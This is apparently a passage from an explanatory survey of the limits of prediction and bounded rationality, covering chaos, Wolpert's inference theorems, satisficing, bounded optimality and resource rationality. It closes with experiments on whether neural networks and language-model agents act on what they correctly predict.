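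| Measure and nudge it after every bounce | 4 millimetres, each time | 2.3 bits per bounce, 232 in all |

Both methods use the same total amount of information, but the first is physically impossible, while the second needs only a decent camera and a quick, accurate way to push the ball. Chaos also helps the second method a little, because a small push has a large effect a few bounces later.

Heninger's limit still holds for his own version of the game, where the player can't touch the ball after launching it. Chaos therefore restricts an agent less when it can observe and act more often. Someone who must decide today whether to hold a wedding outdoors a month from now can't change the weather, but can hire a tent so that the outcome is acceptable either way. Avoiding chaos can also mean giving something up, since a player who stays away from the bumpers never collects their points.

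### Devices that have to predict themselves

Even perfect measurements wouldn't let a device predict everything in its own universe. David Wolpert proved this in *Physical limits of inference* (2007), using a general description of devices that observe, predict or remember. Someone sets up the device with a yes-or-no question, and the device later answers. The proof doesn't depend on chaos, quantum physics or any limit on computing.

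Suppose a device must say by noon whether a lamp will be off at noon, and it answers by turning that same lamp on for "yes" or leaving it off for "no". If the lamp is on at noon, the device has answered "yes", which is wrong because the lamp isn't off. If the lamp is off, the device has answered "no", which is also wrong. Anyone standing nearby could answer correctly by looking at the lamp.

Two devices can cause the same trouble for each other. If A has to predict whether B's lamp will be on, and B has to predict whether A's lamp will be off, then A is right only when the lamps match and B only when they differ, as in matching pennies.

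Wolpert also defines a stronger ability, in which one device can make another take up any question and can then correctly report the answer. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates his result that no two devices can do this to each other, so at most one device in a universe could do it to all the others. *Physical limits of inference* extends the framework to devices that control things, with similar impossibility results.

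These theorems rule out an agent that predicts everything, including its own answers. They give no reason to expect large errors about snow, share prices or other things that don't depend on the prediction. The precision of the measurements and the time available matter much more for those predictions.

### From general limits to particular feats

Genewein and colleagues tabulate the limits that would apply even to a superintelligence, by which they mean a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at almost everything.

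| Kind of limit | Their examples |
|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of light and the limits of Landauer, Bremermann and Bekenstein |
| Real time | Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather that no simulation can replace |
| Physical manipulation | Arrangements of matter that nobody can make with finite space and energy, and the time it takes to build anything |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and measurements of finite precision |
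| Complexity | Problems that take too long to solve, at least in the worst case |
| Logic | Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem |

They caution that these limits don't make it easy to say whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain, or restore the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity.

To show that a limit rules out a task, someone must also show how much of the limited resource the task requires. A short calculation rules out predicting a pinball's path through 100 untouched bounces. Nobody can do the same calculation for curing ageing, because nobody knows which measurements and treatments a cure would need. The computing needed to simulate a brain might vary greatly depending on how much detail the simulation has to include. Restoring lost species raises a different problem, because the genome of an animal that left no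 remains may no longer exist anywhere that an instrument could read it.

The less exact limits in the table may also matter sooner than the famous ones. An AI accelerator could become a billion times more efficient before it reached Landauer's minimum. But even a superintelligence would have to wait ten years to find out whether a treatment prevents an illness that takes ten years to appear, unless it had a reliable enough simulation of the body.

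## Standards for agents with limited time and computing power

A driver has to deliver parcels to 30 villages and wants to get home as early as possible. An ideal agent would know the shortest tour at once, but the driver's laptop takes an hour to find it. If she waits for the answer, she may get home later than if she had set off immediately on a slightly longer route. Russell and Subramanian proposed judging agents by what their machines can do. They call the ability to eventually find the choice that was best at the start "calculative rationality", and consider it of little practical value because a chess program that has it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.

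What such a driver ought to do depends on how a standard of rationality should count the time and effort of deciding.

### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people satisfice, meaning they set an aspiration level and take the first option that meets it instead of searching for the best one. Thorstad's *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022) gives the example of someone booking a hotel for a conference. She wants a room under $150, within five miles, with at least three stars and breakfast. She looks at hotels one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions.

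Suppose each hotel has an overall score from 1 to 10, all scores are equally common, and checking a hotel is as bad as losing 0.5 points.

| Lowest acceptable score | Hotels checked, on average | Average score of the hotel booked | Score minus cost of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| 9 | 5 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

Someone who insists on the best possible hotel does no better overall than someone who books the first one she sees. Stopping at 8 is the best way to search, so satisficing also maximises expected utility here. But working out the right level requires knowing how common good hotels are, which a visitor may not know. Russell and Subramanian note that researchers have calculated the best aspiration levels for some problems, but they think Simon's work didn't lead to a general account of how limited agents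 should decide.

Satisficing can also lead to choices that look foolish. Thorstad points out that the searcher treats a $149 room and a $1 room alike, ignores anything she didn't list, and won't accept a small failing in exchange for a large advantage. She might reject an excellent $100 hotel because it is six miles away, then book a barely acceptable one for nearly $150.

The philosopher Michael Slote went further than Simon and proposed that an action is right if it is good enough, even when a better one is available with no added drawbacks. In his example, someone selling a house could get a higher price with no delay or risk but is content with less. Thorstad replies that the seller has no good reason to refuse free money, since she could at least give it to charity. The hotel search doesn't support Slote's view, because there the searcher stops early only to avoid the burden of searching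 further.

### Counting the cost of thinking

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary maximisation of expected utility, which he called Type I rationality, from Type II rationality, which also takes into account the time and effort spent deliberating. Suppose the driver has three programs for planning her tour, and she cares only about when she gets home.

| Program | Minutes to plan | Minutes to drive | Minutes until home |
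|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to the nearest village not yet visited | 0 | 320 | 320 |
| Start with that tour and try to improve it | 5 | 305 | 310 |
| Find the shortest tour | 60 | 300 | 360 |

The quick rule gets her home 40 minutes earlier than the exact calculation, although its route is 20 minutes longer. Five minutes of planning is better still, because it saves 15 minutes of driving.

Good had single decisions in mind, such as which lines of play a chess program should examine before its next move. Russell and Subramanian object that choosing the best way to deliberate about a single decision is often harder than making the decision. For today's tour, the driver's laptop would do best to go straight to the shortest route and stop, which takes a fraction of a second, but only someone who already knew the route could choose that method.

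### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian instead assess the program that produces all of an agent's decisions. Bounded optimality means running the program that performs best among those a given machine can run in a given environment:

l* = arg max(l ∈ L_M) V(l, M, **E**)

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, **E** is the set of environments the agent may face, and V is the expected utility of running program l on M in those environments. An ideal rational agent has the policy with the highest value, whereas a bounded-optimal agent has the best policy its machine can carry out in time. A policy can be computable but not feasible on a given machine, because the program might find the right action too late.

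The best program depends on the machine. On a laptop 20 times faster, finding the shortest tour takes 3 minutes, so the driver gets home after 303 minutes, compared with just over 305 with the program that improves the quick tour. The environment matters too. If she plans the tour once and drives it on 250 days, an hour of planning on the old laptop adds only 0.24 minutes a day.

Russell and Subramanian prove which program is best for simple agents. Their agents choose among decision rules, each with a running time t and a quality q, which is the expected utility of acting on the rule's answer without delay. If each second of delay lowers utility by c, the best program is the single rule with the highest q − ct. If there is a known deadline instead, the best program is the rule with the highest q among those that finish in time.

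An uncertain deadline can make it worth running several rules in turn. Russell and Subramanian use the example of a machine that sorts letters and must decide on each one before the next arrives. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the machine has rules with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The most accurate rule finishes in time only 30% of the time, so its value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule gives the machine the quick answer half the time and the better answer 30% of the time:

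0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

The 5-second rule alone also scores 0.25, and no other sequence scores higher.

A designer who doesn't know the deadlines can run the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. This sequence matches the best program for a 7-second deadline within 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, or in under 4 seconds on a machine four times as fast. Russell and Subramanian prove that a fourfold increase in speed is always enough when the programs being combined are the best for their deadlines. If nothing signals the deadline, the program also needs an aspiration level to determine when to stop, much as Simon's searcher does.

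Limits on computing can improve results when several agents interact. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, two unlimited players both defect in the last round. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore brings no reward, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that players with limited memory can cooperate in almost every round. In the simplest case, a player has too little memory to count the rounds and so can't tell which one is last.

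If a machine can run only finitely many programs, at least one of them must be bounded optimal, but we may not know which. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them would do best in chess tournaments against grandmasters, but Russell and Subramanian write that they cannot yet say which.

### Paying to depart from a default

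*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) describes a limited agent without specifying its program. The agent starts with a default policy p₀, which gives the probability that it would take each action without thinking. Thinking uses resources and changes these probabilities to p.

Ortega and Braun assume that the resources needed to narrow down the possibilities depend only on the probability of the result, that the amounts needed for successive steps add up, and that a less probable result takes more. Only a logarithm satisfies all three assumptions, so the amount needed to narrow the possibilities to a set with probability P is −(1/β) ln P. Halving a set of equally likely possibilities always takes the same amount, whether from 64 to 32 or from 2 to 1. The resource level β is high when thinking takes few resources. The idea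 comes from Landauer's bound on the energy needed to erase a bit, but the resource can be time, money or anything else.

The agent then maximises its expected utility minus the charge:

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/p₀(x))

The solution is

p(x) = p₀(x) e^(βU(x)) ÷ Σ p₀(x′) e^(βU(x′))

If two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the default policy chooses each with equal probability, the agent picks the better action with probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73 at β = 1 and e³/(e³ + 1) ≈ 0.95 at β = 3.

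| Chance of picking the better action | Utility minus charge, β = 1 | Utility minus charge, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (default) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

Always picking the better action is a mistake at both levels, because raising the chance of picking it by the last few percentage points takes more thinking than the gain justifies. At β = 0 the agent follows its default, and as β rises without limit it becomes an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. A bad default matters less as β rises. An agent that would take the better action only 10% of the time without thinking takes it 23% of the time at β = 1 and 69% at β = 3.

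Ortega and Braun compare β to the number of options an agent samples at random before taking the best one it has seen. They prove that choosing by β and choosing by sampling become nearly identical as β and the number of samples grow, but by then both almost always pick the best option. With few samples the match is poor. For example, an agent that draws three times from two equally common options finds the better one 87.5% of the time, whereas the corresponding β gives 95%.

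A greater weakness is that the penalty ignores how hard it is to work out which way to move from the default, and depends only on how far the agent moves. Suppose a prize is in the left box if a certain number is prime and in the right box otherwise. If the agent's default is to pick each box with equal probability, the penalty for always choosing correctly is 0.69/β, whether the number is 7 or has 300 digits. The formula doesn't reflect the hardness results for inference and planning. Ortega and Braun leave the connection with computing time and memory for future work.

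They also apply the formula to beliefs, with a negative β for an agent that expects the worst. The traveller thinks the pass is 70% likely to be open, and β = −0.1 lowers this to 46%. The pass is then worth 5.8, so the traveller takes the valley road, which is worth 6. This is one way to model caution, but the 46% is no longer a forecast, because it depends on how much the traveller wants to arrive by lunch.

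### Testing the idea on people

Psychologists have used bounded optimality to reinterpret human errors. Lieder (2020) considers people rational if their mental strategies make the best use of their limited time and brainpower, and calls this resource rationality. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose understanding human cognition in general this way.

One of their examples is anchoring, in which people estimate a number by starting from an initial guess and often adjust it too little. This may be sensible if every adjustment takes time. Suppose a guess is off by 16 minutes, each adjustment halves the error, and each minute of error costs 1 cent. If an adjustment costs 3 cents, the second is worth making because it cuts the error from 8 minutes to 4 and saves 4 cents. The third would save only 2 cents, so it is best to stop with an estimate 4 minutes too close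 to the first guess. If adjustments cost 1.5 cents, or each minute of error costs 2 cents, the third adjustment is worth making and the error falls to 2 minutes.

Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman tested this in two experiments published in 2018. They controlled what participants knew about the quantities they were estimating, varied the penalties for time and error separately, and let people take as long as they liked. People adjusted their starting guess less when the penalty for time was higher, and more when the penalty for error was higher. This happened whether they came up with the guess themselves or the experimenters gave them one.

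The result is evidence against the view that anchoring is a fixed flaw, unaffected by costs. It is weaker evidence that people make the best use of their time, since almost any theory in which people trade speed for accuracy predicts an effect in the same direction. More generally, a researcher free to assume any costs and available strategies could make nearly any behaviour look optimal, just as any behaviour maximises some utility function. These experiments partly avoid that problem because the researchers set the costs of time and error, though they couldn't set the mental effort each adjustment took.

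### Deciding how to decide

Thinking takes time and computing power, and so does working out how much to think. Thorstad gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She could pick an amount, or first choose a method for working one out. She could also deliberate about which method to use, and then about how to deliberate about methods. Each step seems to improve on the one before for the same reason, so there is no obvious place to stop. The economist John Conlisk discussed this regress in 1996 as a problem for any theory that treats deliberation as one more use of resources to optimise.

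The delivery driver faces this problem too. The best of her three programs gets her home 10 minutes earlier than the quick rule. If comparing the programs takes 12 minutes, she should skip the comparison and use the quick rule, but finding that out may also take time. Ortega and Braun call the result paradoxical, because an agent with limited resources would have to solve a harder problem than an agent with unlimited resources.

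Another economist, Barton Lipman, tried to resolve the regress in 1991 by treating the infinite series of problems as a single problem that includes every option at every level. The rational choice is then the best option in that larger problem. Thorstad doubts that people face anything like it, because the effort of reasoning rises quickly from level to level while the benefit soon shrinks. The larger problem may also have no acceptable solution. In a related model by Philippe Mongin, a solution exists only if the agent takes the same action whatever the state of the world, which means ignoring all evidence.

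The philosopher Jon Elster suggested stopping at some level and satisficing. Thorstad agrees that people should act without further deliberation at some point, but he objects that satisficing doesn't explain why. A person who satisfices still has to choose the aspiration level, the order in which to consider options and when to lower the aspiration level, and each choice can require deliberation.

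Russell and Subramanian's standard suggests a different answer, in which the agent doesn't have to find its own program. A software company might spend 1,000 hours (60,000 minutes) choosing a route planner that saves 10 minutes on each of a million trips, or 10 million minutes in total, and no driver has to think about the choice. Evolution can also find a program without calculating anything, because animals with better ways of deciding leave more offspring. In Ortega and Braun's similar reply, the agent searches until its resources run out and never reasons about its limits, though an observer can describe the result as a trade-off.

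This reply explains how an agent can decide well without an infinite series of calculations. It doesn't guarantee that the agent has the best program, since designers have limited time too, and evolution can only favour rules that worked in past environments. But a program can be the best for its machine even if nobody knows it, and designers can come close to the best program without identifying it. Russell and Subramanian prove that if an agent learns decision rules within ε of the best for their running times, and estimates their quality to within ε_q, its program falls short of the best by at most ε + 2ε_q.

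Thorstad's own solution is to assess each level separately. Booking a hotel is rational if no other booking has a higher expected utility. Satisficing is rational if no other way of searching has a higher expected utility, after counting the effort. A rational method can therefore produce an irrational booking. The economist Frank Knight accepted the odd conclusion that it is rational to be irrational when thinking takes more effort than it is worth. Simon avoided this conclusion by counting an action as rational if it results from appropriate deliberation.

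Thorstad uses a puzzle to argue, against Simon, that a sensible use of effort doesn't make the resulting answer rational. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5. In experiments, people answer such puzzles more slowly and less confidently than versions without a tempting wrong answer, so they seem to notice the risk of error. Trusting a shortcut that usually works may have been a sensible use of effort, but the answer is still wrong. People withdraw it when someone explains the mistake, which they would have no reason to do if sensible effort made the answer rational.

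Separating the levels explains this well, but it doesn't help the hotel guest search better. If satisficing was her best method, she has no reason to search differently, even though her booking was irrational. Judging the booking irrational is useful to her only if someone points out the better room before she pays.

### Whether an unreachable ideal still guides

Thorstad holds that rationality can't require people to use methods beyond their abilities. In *Inquiry under bounds*, he follows Simon in starting with how people should work out what to prefer, intend or believe, rather than with what their conclusions should be. On this view, a limited agent needs good methods of inquiry, whether or not an unlimited agent would use similar ones.

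The ideal is still useful as a benchmark for limited agents. Bounded optimality keeps the ideal's probabilities, utilities and expected value, and changes only the set of available policies. An ideal driver would get home in 300 minutes, while the best program on the old laptop gets the real driver home in 310. A faster laptop can therefore save her at most 10 minutes. She can calculate this limit even though she can't act as the ideal driver would.

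Staffel (2018), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, makes a stronger claim for the ideal, arguing that people benefit from coming closer to it even if they never reach it. Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, explains this by comparing two kinds of goods. Coming second for a dream job brings no benefit, but learning more of a language helps even someone who will never be fluent, and Staffel thinks rationality is more like the language.

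Her main evidence concerns beliefs whose probabilities don't add up. Earlier, a traveller gave a 40% chance that snow had blocked the pass and a 70% chance that it hadn't, and a bookmaker could make a sure 10 cents from them. Lowering each figure by 2.5 points halves the sure loss. It also makes the beliefs more accurate whatever the weather. We can measure inaccuracy by the sum of the squared errors, where lower is better:

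| Beliefs (blocked, open) | Sure loss | Inaccuracy if blocked | Inaccuracy if open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 70% | 10 cents | 0.850 | 0.250 |
| 37.5%, 67.5% | 5 cents | 0.846 | 0.246 |
| 35%, 65% | None | 0.845 | 0.245 |
| 30%, 70% | None | 0.980 | 0.180 |

In the last row, lowering only the first figure also makes the beliefs consistent, but they become less accurate if the pass is blocked. Staffel claims only that some ways of making beliefs consistent guarantee a gain. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek accepts the general strategy but argues that it needs a small change.

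Staffel's theory is for evaluating thinkers from the outside and includes no guidance on how they can improve. Jackson finds this disappointing in a theory meant for people who fall short of the ideal. The lack of guidance is clearest with the demand for logical omniscience. Staffel suggests that a student's evidence supports certainty about a logical truth she hasn't yet proved, although a student who is 50% sure may hold her belief rationally when one who is certain does not. Jackson doubts that evidence always supports such truths, because it could then support conclusions that the student would never reach, however much time she had. The definition of an ideal rational agent matches Staffel's view here, since it refers to everything the agent's observations support.

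Staffel also allows limited thinkers to depart from the ideal on purpose. If there is a one in a thousand chance that a landslide has closed the valley road, the traveller can believe the road is open and leave landslides out of the calculation. Staffel thinks such beliefs exist to simplify reasoning, and that the slight inconsistency they cause is acceptable when little is at stake.

### When coming closer makes things worse

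In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved the theory of the second best, which says that if one condition for an ideal outcome can't be met, meeting the others may not be best. *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* (Daoust 2024) argues that the same problem can arise for Bayesian reasoners and for groups that divide up the work of inquiry.

Two faults that cancel each other out are enough to cause it. Suppose a traveller always underestimates the chance of a blocked pass by 15 percentage points, which makes the pass look 1.5 better than it is. The traveller is also timid and takes the pass only if it looks at least 1.5 better than the valley road, which is always worth 6. On half of mornings, the true chance of a blocked pass is 45%, so the pass is worth 5.5. On the other half, the chance is 30%, so the pass is worth 7.

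| Forecast | Timid? | Choice at 45% | Choice at 30% | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | Yes | Valley | Pass | 6.50 |
| Too low | No | Pass | Pass | 6.25 |
| Correct | Yes | Valley | Valley | 6.00 |
| Correct | No | Valley | Pass | 6.50 |

With both faults, the traveller makes the same choices as an ideal agent, and correcting only one of them makes the traveller worse off. This shows that a more accurate forecast can lead to worse choices when the rule for using it stays the same. It doesn't refute Staffel's results about consistency, which compare the accuracy of beliefs and the losses from particular bets.

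In *Second best epistemology*, DiPaolo (2019) distinguishes norms of perfection, which describe how a perfect agent would behave, from norms of compensation, which describe how imperfect agents should make up for their faults. The rule that one should check a sum twice is a norm of compensation, since someone who never made mistakes would gain nothing by following it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies that the distinction shows how both kinds of norm could be correct, but doesn't give anyone who rejects norms of compensation a reason to accept them.

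The traveller has such a reason if the forecasts can't be corrected, because staying timid raises the average from 6.25 to 6.50. But the right amount of timidity depends on the size of the error. A traveller who suspects that the forecasts are wrong, but doesn't know by how much or in which direction, can't calculate how to compensate. They would do better to record the forecasts and the actual snow, then compare how different rules would have turned out.

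## Experiments on systems that predict and act

In 2011 Joel Veness and his co-authors built a working approximation of AIXI and described it in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. Their program modelled only environments that depend on a limited stretch of recent history, and sampled possible futures instead of searching them all. It learned small games, such as noughts and crosses and a simplified poker, from rewards alone.

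Most developers since then have instead trained large networks to predict data or earn rewards, without specifying how the networks should represent their environment. This method doesn't guarantee that better prediction will improve steering, so researchers have to test whether it does.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Given the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, it predicted the next ones. Its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit, and its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planets don't move.

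The researchers tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics by giving it 1% of the true gravitational forces on the planets of our solar system and training it to fill in the rest, which it did badly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², but the search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

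The comparison is slightly unfair, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network couldn't have learned the mass from positions. But the extra training included two true forces from each test orbit, which is enough to set the scale for that orbit. Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 the positions in five solar systems, with ten true force values for each system, without labeling them as forces. Most of the models' estimates were poor too.

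The same study suggests that the networks instead learn roughly what they need to predict the next step. Networks trained on records of the board game Othello almost always picked legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one further to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board, but one with the same legal moves as the right one. Training on Othello games still helped with other tasks. A transformer trained this way learned to tell which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

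In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues represented positions as ordinary numbers instead, added noise to the training data, and varied how many past positions the network could see. They measured how well a linear formula could recover the force, or the shape of the orbit, from the network's internal activity.

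| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough for Newton's method. If r is the planet's position, a its acceleration and Δt a short time step,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

A network that sees only two positions has to work out the force term itself, so a close fit for the force is partly a by-product of accurate prediction. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done. It predicted more accurately because one noisy position matters less, although its method was further from Newton's.

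This difference could matter for steering. A spacecraft that fires its engine leaves its old ellipse but still obeys the law of force. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to work better in unfamiliar situations, though they didn't test this. Neither team's data included actions, so neither network could learn what an action would do. The results are therefore compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which is about agents that achieve many goals, not systems that only observe.

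### Plans in an agent without an explicit model

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned Sokoban from rewards over 250 million moves. Nobody had given it a model of the puzzle or a procedure for planning.

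Bush and colleagues trained simple readouts on the agent's internal activity to predict, for each square, the direction, if any, from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These readouts did much better than ones given only the board. The predicted moves formed paths from boxes to targets, and the paths grew from both ends as the agent computed. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the predictions improved during the wait.

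A network may contain information that doesn't affect its behavior, so the researchers also changed the agent's plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, then altered the agent's activity to mark the short route as unused and point the agent towards the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size in random directions.

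| Layer edited | Agent's own route: plan edit | Agent's own route: random edit | Route of a box: plan edit | Route of a box: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The experiment by Richens and colleagues couldn't provide this kind of evidence, because their agents planned with explicit models from the start. Here, an agent trained only for reward learned to predict the effects of its actions and used those predictions. The evidence is limited because the random edits gave very uneven results, each set of 200 levels came from rotating and reflecting 25 handmade ones, and the agent's layers had the same grid layout as the puzzle. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

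The two studies show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has information it could use to steer, and that lacking a built-in model doesn't rule it out. They don't show that networks trained to act learn how their environment works while networks trained to predict don't, because the studies differ in too many ways besides what the networks were trained to do.

### Working out the best action and choosing another

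A system can also have the right information and fail to act on it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma2 language models on a game with several buttons, each of which pays a random reward around its own average. A good player has to try unfamiliar buttons as well as press the best one so far. The standard method, UCB, gives each button a score that combines its average reward with a bonus for having been pressed rarely. In a common version,

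score = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n is the number for that button. Suppose one button has averaged 0.5 over 20 presses and another 0.3 over two. Their scores are 1.06 and 2.06, so the player should press the second.

Schmied and colleagues told the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to calculate these scores and act on them. It identified the best button in 87% of its calculations. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% according to their introduction) it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. In games with ten buttons and 50 presses, it never pressed about a third of the buttons.

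The right comparison here is with UCB rather than an ideal agent. Exploring may not increase the total when only a few presses remain. With 20 buttons and 50 presses, the two larger models came closer to the best possible total than UCB did, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the short game. Their results clearly show that the model didn't follow the method it had just carried out, but they are weaker evidence that it chose badly.

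One possible explanation is that a language model learns to state facts and to choose actions as two separate predictions. Zhu points out that training on text can teach a network both what follows from an action and which action someone would take, depending on the text before the gap it has to fill. The second prediction need not agree with the first. In a similar case, the smallest Gemma2 model pressed one button 96% of the time when that button appeared many times in the record of play, even when the reward was low. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this behavior comes from training on text.

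The gap can be narrowed. When the researchers made the models press every button once at the start, the largest came close to UCB. Training the smallest model on rewards raised the share of buttons it tried by 12 percentage points, and an extra reward for untried buttons raised that share from 50% to 70%. A later study of small models, *PaperGuide* (2026), used a similar game with three buttons. A model trained to read scientific papers acted on its correct calculations 50% of the time, compared with 42% for a standard model of the same size. Both figures are low, given that a random press would be right a third of the time.

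### Newer systems that read correctly and act wrongly

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, ran a much larger test on recent systems, using 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer service, web browsing and other tasks. In each situation, they asked a system to choose the next action from a list and, separately, to answer factual questions such as whether the last action had worked. Seventeen of the 18 systems chose quickly without writing out their reasoning. The other was OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-6.1 Sol.

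| System | All facts right | Action right | Action wrong when all facts are right | Action wrong when some fact is wrong | Share of wrong actions that follow correct facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-9B | 60% | 63% | 31% | 48% | 49% |
| JEV | 83% | 76% | 21% | 38% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89% | 81% | 17% | 32% | 81% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 88% | 11% | 30% | 85% |

In this selection, the systems that read the situation better also choose better actions, but this pattern doesn't always hold. Two other systems, Eikos-27B and Torchcast-27B, answered all the questions correctly in 85% and 86% of situations, but chose the right action in 80% and 68%.

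Li and colleagues emphasise the last column, which rises with accuracy. Part of that rise is arithmetic. If a system gets the facts right in 94% of situations, then 94% of its wrong actions would follow correct answers even if facts and actions were unrelated. GPT-6.1 Sol is still nearly three times as likely to act wrongly after a factual mistake as after a correct answer, and it acts wrongly after correct answers a third as often as Kev-9B does.

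The questions may also leave out something the action depends on, so Li and colleagues generated situations in which the answers fully determine the right action. Some models answered every question correctly and chose perfectly when given only the facts, but were 20 to 45 percentage points less accurate when they had to both answer the questions and choose the action from the full record. A short program that worked out the action from the models' own answers was right 96% to 100% of the time. In the simulated households, telling JEV its next subgoal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while giving it facts raised it by at most 5. So a system can know the situation and still lack a plan. The questions concern the present situation, though, so they only partly test whether a system can predict what its actions will do.

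### Measuring the gap between belief and action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to measure beliefs, values and actions separately. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activity and its values from the moves it chose, then calculated

gap = highest expected value of any move − expected value of the move chosen

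using the estimated beliefs for both terms. The traveller who thinks the pass is worth 7 and takes the valley road, worth 6, has a gap of 1. Okcu and colleagues separate this from what the agent could gain by knowing its exact situation, which for the traveller was 1.8.

Over 3,194 moves, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to move at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned. But its estimated beliefs became vaguer. In situations the readouts hadn't seen in training, they identified the exact square 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after it. Perhaps the activity just before a move no longer carries the position because the model has already chosen.

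These figures depend on weak estimates of the model's values. The estimated values predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after, while guessing among the four directions would get 25%. Okcu and colleagues also estimated the values separately for the two stages, so the two gaps may not be in the same units.

Other parts of the study depend less on these estimates. In the cases examined, the model's preferred move changed 682 times while it reasoned. Only 14 of these changes coincided with a change in whether it answered questions about the current state correctly. Adding a sentence that endorsed the model's second choice always changed its preference when the model was less than 70% sure, and did so 63% of the time when it was at least 95% sure. Editing its internal activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time,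 no more often than a random edit. This result may differ from the Sokoban agent's because the networks differ, or only because nobody has found the right place to edit this one.

### Whether more capable models are more consistent

If AI systems come closer to the ideal agent as they become more capable, their choices should fit a utility function better. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) report this pattern for language models in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. More capable models had fewer circular preferences, and the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes.

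These forced choices hide any gaps in a model's preferences. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences models express are unstable and change with how the researcher presents the question. A model can also easily be consistent without caring about anything. If it always picked the outcome with the shorter description, it would never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and its choices would fit a utility function exactly. Mazeika and colleagues found a real regularity in how models answer, but we need further evidence to show that the same utilities guide a model through a long task.

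In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues (2026) had models attempt each task repeatedly and divided their errors into bias, which recurs in every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They defined incoherence as the share of the error due to variance. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors were. The effect of model size depended on the task, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

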